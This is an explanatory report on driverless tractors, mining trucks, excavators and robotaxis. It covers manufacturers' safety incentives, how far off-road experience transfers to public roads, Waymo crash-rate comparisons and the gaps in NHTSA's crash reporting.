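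People in the trade disagree about the cause. An industry insider blamed Monarch's refusal to change its strategy and said that technology founders often don't understand farms. Brett Davis, the head of the dealers' association, pointed to venture capital. Venture investors want rapid growth and a profitable sale, while tractor dealers need a manufacturer that will still supply parts years later. The two explanations are compatible, since a company under pressure to grow has less time to find out what farmers need.

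### What the incentives do to safety

Deere has much more to lose from a serious accident than Monarch did. It can pay large damages, and a death under one of its driverless tractors could hurt sales of its ordinary ones. This probably helps explain why Deere started with tillage, released the kit slowly and requires someone to visit the field after a tractor stops for a person.

Damages alone might not make a manufacturer careful. Suppose a tractor tills 10 acres an hour and earns Deere its original fee of about $4 an acre, or $40 an hour. Suppose also that making the software stop more readily would prevent one death in every 10 million hours but cause more false stops. If annoyed farmers then used a driver for a tenth of the work, Deere would lose $4 an hour in fees. If each death cost Deere $20 million in damages, the change would save it only $2 an hour, so the more dangerous setting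 would be more profitable.

The answer changes if a death also drives customers away. If the death cost Deere $200 million in total, preventing it would be worth $20 an hour, and the safer setting would clearly pay. These figures are invented, but they suggest that the risk of losing customers gives Deere a stronger reason to protect bystanders than the threat of a lawsuit does. The flat fee Deere tried in 2026 also helps a little, because a false stop no longer costs Deere income that season, although an annoyed farmer may not renew.

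A start-up with a few months of cash, by contrast, doesn't have $200 million to lose, so a possible legal claim years later matters less to it than running out of money soon. It also has to show progress to raise its next round, which gives it a reason to call a product autonomous early. Monarch's history fits this pattern, although nobody has shown that its investors pushed it into the claims Burks describes.

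Calling a tractor "fully autonomous" too early is dangerous even when it works as its engineers expect. A dealer who believes the claim may tell a grower that nobody needs to watch the tractor. The grower may then walk away from a machine whose designers assumed somebody would be nearby to stop it.

Large manufacturers also make early claims, as Deere and Case IH did around 2011 about their driverless grain cart tractors. Those claims probably did little harm, because farmers couldn't buy the tractors and so couldn't rely on them.

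Deere can test carefully how well its tractors detect people and still have good commercial reasons to keep the results private. If it published how often its tractors fail to detect people, competitors could try to beat that rate and injured people's lawyers could quote it. Customers also notice false stops far more often than missed detections, so their complaints mostly push engineers to make the tractor stop less often.

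Buyers could set their own conditions. Before ordering, a dealer could ask for an independent test of detection and stopping in the conditions where customers will use the tractor, and for a written list of the tasks it can do with nobody aboard. If the manufacturer is a young company, the dealer could also require it to deposit its software and repair tools with a third party, who would release them if the company failed. The test and the list would have shown Burks whether its ten tractors could work alone before it borrowed the money to buy them.

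## What carries over to vehicles on public roads

A dealer who asks for a tractor test in local conditions assumes that a good record in one place may not hold in another. Likewise, good records in mines and on farms may not hold for driverless cars and trucks on public roads, because the settings differ in at least six ways that affect safety.

| | Mine with driverless trucks | Field during driverless tillage | Public road |
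|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Often around 40 km/h | Up to 19 km/h | About 40 km/h on city streets, 100 km/h or more on highways |
| Who is present | Trained workers, mostly in vehicles that broadcast their position | Usually nobody, now and then a neighbor or a child | Anyone, including children, cyclists and drunk drivers |
| Who controls the site | The mine operator | The farmer, partly | No single company |
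| Is stopping safe? | Usually, though other trucks may have to wait | Nearly always | Only in some places |
| How often is the scene new? | Seldom on haul roads, more often around excavators | Seldom, apart from weather and the state of the crop | On most taxi trips |
| Who must report accidents? | The mine, to its regulator | Nobody has a special duty for driverless machines in the US | Companies that a federal order names |

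### Speed, strangers and unfamiliar scenes

A car at 100 km/h covers 27.8 m every second. With a half-second delay and braking at 7 m/s², which is reasonable for good tires on dry pavement, it travels 13.9 m before the brakes act and 55.1 m while braking, or about 69 m in total. The tractor in the earlier example stopped from 12 km/h in 4.4 m. If the car could detect obstacles only within 24 m, the range of Deere's current kit, it would have to stay below about 55 km/h to stop in time. A loaded truck can't brake as hard as a car. At an assumed 4 m/s², it needs about 110 m to stop from 100 km/h.

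City driving is much closer to off-road work in this respect, since the same car stops from 40 km/h in about 14 m. People are the harder part of city driving, because a taxi company can't train the public, fit their vehicles with screens or discipline anyone who ignores the rules. A mine can do all of this with its water cart drivers, and some still turn into the path of a truck.

Road vehicles also meet stranger situations. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) describes a crash in which a driverless car from the company Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. A freight truck that shuttles along one highway encounters fewer new situations than a taxi does, but it travels at speeds where detecting a hazard late does the most harm.

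### Two views of off-road experience

Kodiak AI, which makes a driving system for trucks, is the clearest example of a company using off-road work as a proving ground. Its driverless trucks work in the Permian Basin, an oil region in Texas and New Mexico, while the company prepares the same system for highways. "The confidence to remove the driver is something a program builds," said Frank Fratrik, its director of safety, in a statement (Kodiak AI, 2026).

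There is a good case for this view. Rough roads shake connectors loose and dust covers lenses, so weak hardware should fail sooner there than on a smooth highway. Staff practice inspecting, dispatching and recovering a truck with nobody aboard. Running without a driver also reveals the small, unrecorded jobs the driver had been doing, such as noticing the smell of a hot brake. The company gains paid operating hours at lower speeds and around fewer members of the public.

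The opposing view is that mines and fields are safe mainly because people stay out of them. Haight and Burgess-Limerick made this point about underground mines, and Anne Katten, the farmworkers' advocate, made a similar one about tillage in the Midwest. None of them was discussing highways, but their reasoning applies even more strongly there. If a locked gate prevents most accidents, a good safety record mainly shows that keeping people out is effective. Ten times as many hours behind the gate would add little evidence about how the vehicle responds to a cyclist and could make a company overconfident.

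Both views can be right, because one is mostly about learning to build and run the vehicle and the other about proving it is safe. The experience of two companies that moved between the settings helps to distinguish these two problems.

### Kodiak prepares oilfield trucks for the highway

By the end of June 2026, Kodiak had 35 trucks working commercially in the Permian Basin with nobody in the cab. One customer, Atlas Energy Solutions, plans to expand its fleet from 28 trucks to 100 by mid-2027 and expects them to start using public highways early that year, according to *100 Kodiak driverless trucks are headed for public roads* (Knutsson, 2026).

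Kodiak uses one software architecture for every kind of work but writes a separate safety case for each environment. Its highway case builds on the one it completed for the oilfield. The company tracks its progress with its Autonomy Readiness Measure, the share of the claims and evidence in the safety case that are "materially complete". The highway measure was 84% in February, 86% in April, 91% in July and 93% at the end of August.

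The 93% figure measures finished paperwork and tests, not safety. Kodiak AI says most of the remaining work is final verification and validation, which could still turn up problems. At the average pace since February, about 1.5 points a month, the last seven points would take until January 2027. At August's pace of two points a month, Kodiak would finish in mid-December.

In September, Kodiak said its trucks were driving between Dallas and Houston without the safety observer taking control, and that it planned to remove the observer by the end of 2026 (Heavy Duty Trucking, *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks*, 2026). Its chief executive, Don Burnette, repeated the plan in an interview with Hays (*Kodiak ready to 'pull the driver' and launch unsupervised driverless trucks*, 2026). Runs without a takeover are encouraging but limited evidence. By the rule of three, even 100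 in a row would not rule out the observer being needed about once in 33 runs.

Customers seem willing to bet on the result. In late October, DTL Transport placed the order reported in *Kodiak announces historic order for driverless trucks* (Guthrie, 2026). But on December 1, *Inside Kodiak AI's push toward driverless long-haul freight* (Fisher, 2026) still described the company as nearing its driverless highway debut. Kodiak has shown that it can run a commercial driverless service off the highway, but it hasn't yet shown that this service leads to a safe one on the highway.

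The oilfield hours are also too few to settle the question statistically. If we assume that truck drivers have one fatal crash every 60 million miles and that each of Kodiak's 35 trucks covers 50,000 miles a year, the fleet would have to run for about a century without a fatal crash to show that it was no worse than human drivers. Even then, the miles would be on oilfield roads rather than highways. Kodiak accepts this point in practice by having a separate safety case for highways.

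The oilfield can supply a working organization and tested equipment. That helps a lot, but other companies have managed without the oilfield. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, has the best published safety record of any driverless road service, and it built that record by driving on public roads.

### Bedrock brings road experience to construction

Engineers have also moved from driverless cars to off-road machines. A team that included former Waymo engineers founded Bedrock Robotics in San Francisco in 2024 to automate excavators. Its retrofit kit adds sensors and computers to an existing machine, and the company says installing the kit takes less than a day and leaves no permanent changes.

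In February 2026, Bedrock set a target of running its first excavators without operators later that year. It met the target in mid-August, after supervised work on active sites. The customers include Sundt Construction, at a water treatment project in Nevada, and Champion Site Prep in Texas, according to Move the Needle's *Bedrock Robotics raises $600 million as autonomous excavators enter paid service* (2026). Obando (2026) also names Zachry Construction in *Bedrock Robotics deploys fully autonomous excavators on jobsites*.

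The engineers could apply their experience of detecting people, predicting movement and testing software to construction, but digging was a new problem. An excavator has to coordinate its rotating body, boom, arm and bucket. Each scoop also changes the ground that its software has to interpret for the next one, whereas driving a car leaves the road mostly unchanged. The same difficulty led Felske and colleagues to add a layer for the work process to a method that came from cars.

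Bedrock Robotics raised $600 million in October at a valuation of $4.1 billion, up from $1.75 billion in February (Dina, 2026, *Bedrock Robotics raises $600M at a $4.1bn valuation for robot diggers*). Investors' confidence in the business doesn't show that its excavators are safe. Bedrock Robotics' *Advanced Autonomy for the Built World* advertises lessons from "tens of thousands of hours in the field", but most of those hours must have had an operator aboard, since operator-free work began only in August. A few months of that work on a handful of sites is too little to tell how often the excavators would fail to detect a worker.

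It is still quick to go from founding to paid work with an empty cab in two and a half years or less. That speed suggests that skills transfer more easily than safety evidence between off-road work and public roads, in either direction.

### Crash rates of driverless taxis

The best evidence about driverless vehicles around untrained people comes from taxis. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research group, published an independent study by Teoh and colleagues. It covers about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles, from 2021 to 2024.

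| Crashes per million miles | Waymo without a driver | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death (Waymo) | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury (Waymo) | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle (Waymo) | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious enough to report to police (Teoh and colleagues) | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Injury, among those crashes (Teoh and colleagues) | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |

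Both comparisons leave out freeways and count crashes regardless of fault. Otherwise they work quite differently, because driverless car companies have to report tiny bumps that a human driver would never mention to the police, and this is the main difficulty in comparing their crash rates with those of human drivers.

Waymo deals with this by focusing on crashes that cause injuries or set off airbags. It calculates human crash rates from police records and traffic estimates for the counties where it operates, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because an estimated 32% of them are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction about 74% instead of 82%.

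Teoh and colleagues instead read the crash descriptions and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They reduced 1,692 federal reports from all companies to 977 separate incidents, then removed those that happened off public roads, those in which a human was driving, and those that involved no real crash. Of the 736 that remained, they judged only 159 to be definitely or possibly worth reporting to the police. Sixty-four of these involved a driverless Waymo car. These judgements are subjective, but the researchers counted the doubtful cases against the driverless cars.

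The reduction varied by city. In Phoenix, the rate was 76% lower than for human drivers, compared with 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on two crashes.

In San Francisco, too, Waymo's estimated safety advantage depends heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo compares its cars there with a benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at IIHS use 1.27. The IIHS figure covers the whole urban area and includes only crashes the police recorded, whereas Waymo's gives extra weight to dense districts with more crashes and adds unreported ones. Waymo's own injury crash rate in the city is 0.67, which is 90% below its benchmark but 47% below the IIHS one. The 47% understates the reduction, because Waymo counts minor injuries that the police never hear about. The cars very probably crash less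 than people in San Francisco, but the 90% shouldn't be taken as exact.

About half the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, which prevents injuries much as an empty haul truck cab does. Empty cars can't explain the results for people outside the car, though. Human drivers would be expected to have about 93 crashes that injured a pedestrian over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, and Waymo had seven. Nothing published about mines or farms is nearly as good a test of how well driverless machines detect people.

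Deaths are harder to compare. Nobody died in the 64 crashes, but human drivers on the same kinds of streets were involved in roughly one fatal crash per 45 million miles, so a driver with that rate would have about a one-in-three chance of covering 50 million miles without one. Waymo's later figures combine deaths with serious injuries and work out to about three such crashes, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark.

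The crash rates cover one company in a few cities with little snow. They also leave out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus when no child is crossing. In November 2026, federal regulators were checking whether a Waymo software fix had worked, because its cars had reportedly kept passing stopped school buses illegally. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that nearly 2,900 cars were under scrutiny.

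### What companies must report

Outsiders can check Waymo's figures because of a federal order. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the reports let the agency respond to crashes that raise safety concerns. The order applies if the automation was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. Companies must report crashes that involve a death, a trip to hospital, an opened airbag, or a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. Since June 2025, the threshold for reporting minor damage has been closer to the one for ordinary police reports.

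The federal crash reporting system has serious gaps. Companies don't have to report how many miles they drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for a company that keeps its mileage private. Teoh and colleagues could calculate one only for Waymo. They also found duplicate reports and descriptions that companies had partly or completely blacked out. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports good results but also calls for better federal monitoring. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* objects that the amended order no longer requires some reports and does little about crashes that companies fail to report.

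NHTSA asked in a May 2026 notice, *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, for approval to collect incident reports for three more years. The reporting requirement covers roads that the public can use, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*. A crash between two driverless trucks on a closed oilfield road would therefore not have to be reported, even if the same trucks moved to a highway the next month.

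Even with these gaps, the road data are far better than any data on off-road machines. Researchers can download Waymo's mileage data and match each crash to a federal report. They have only selected summaries and a few companies' own records for mines, and neither for driverless tractors.

### Lessons that transfer

A written operating domain is useful everywhere, and mining has its own version. Felske and colleagues describe requirements from the Earth Moving Equipment Safety Round Table, a mining safety group, that use storyboards of situations such as tailgating, a blind approach or a pedestrian entering the work area. The storyboards set out how the equipment should respond and which conditions, such as dust or darkness, could prevent this. For roads, NHTSA plans to ask for comments on repeatable tests of driverless vehicles that would account for where each one operates, according to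 a rulemaking entry from the Office of Management and Budget.

Every remote vehicle also needs a plan for losing its data link. A car at 100 km/h travels 56 m in two seconds, so it has to handle any immediate danger without help, just as a tractor does. When the link returns, it has to check its surroundings again, as the Christmas Creek collision showed.

People nearby need to know what mode a machine is in. A police officer walking up to a stopped robotaxi can't be sure it will stay still, and neither could the mine workers who tried to board two stopped trucks. Dow (2026) reports in *NHTSA proposes cyan lights for robotaxis, following Mercedes/China* that a draft US rule would standardize cyan lights to show when a vehicle is driving itself. A single color for every company would help, but the mine workers overlooked their trucks' lights, so officers would probably need training as well.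 The lights also wouldn't show whether the car is about to move.

Finally, engineers need to analyze the whole system, including the people around it, because problems can arise even when no part fails. At Jimblebar, a truck made a turn that was in its control system but not marked on any sign at the site. On a public road, a car might correctly detect something ahead and stop as its designers intended, but do so in front of a fire station.

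### Lessons that transfer in part

Reliability testing carries over for parts that face similar stress. A computer that has survived a year of oilfield vibration will probably survive highway vibration too. But a camera that works well enough on a tractor at 12 mph may have too short a range for a truck at 65 mph.

Remote supervision practices such as limiting false alarms and making each display easy to read carry over, but the staffing figures don't. One mine controller can look after 25 trucks partly because a stopped truck can usually wait a few minutes. A taxi that stops across a junction needs help much sooner, and several may need it at once if a power cut knocks out the traffic lights. Better data would help here, because the federal reports don't separate remote staff who steer the car from those who only advise it.

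Operating hours are more useful as evidence the more closely the conditions resemble those on public roads. Hours of driving in the dark on an empty road provide good evidence about a vehicle's lights and lane keeping, but almost none about how it responds to children. A company that wants to use its hours as evidence could report the situations its vehicles encountered, and how often, alongside the total.

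### Lessons that don't transfer

The most effective protection off the road is keeping people away from the machines, which isn't possible on public roads. A city also can't fit every car, bicycle and dog with the site awareness systems that mines use. A road vehicle has to rely on its own sensors for the protection that mines get mainly from fences, procedures and radio.

Driverless vehicles on public roads also lose the protection of stopping on the spot. A tractor that meets something it can't identify can halt, and the worst result is usually that the field is finished late. A car that stops for a sensible reason can still block an ambulance, and somebody could die as a result. In July 2026, the head of NHTSA said there was a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars getting in the way of emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference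 With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* quotes the government's warning that a vehicle that can't deal safely with emergency crews is "a danger to the general public".

A stopped car can also be hit. The car was stationary beforehand in 28 of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, and in 13 two-vehicle crashes the other vehicle hit the stationary car from behind. Many of those stops were probably ordinary ones at lights or in traffic, and Waymo's cars were struck from behind less often per mile than human-driven cars. But when its software is highly uncertain about what to do, a road vehicle often has to keep moving until it finds somewhere safe to stop, so it must still detect people and steer around them.
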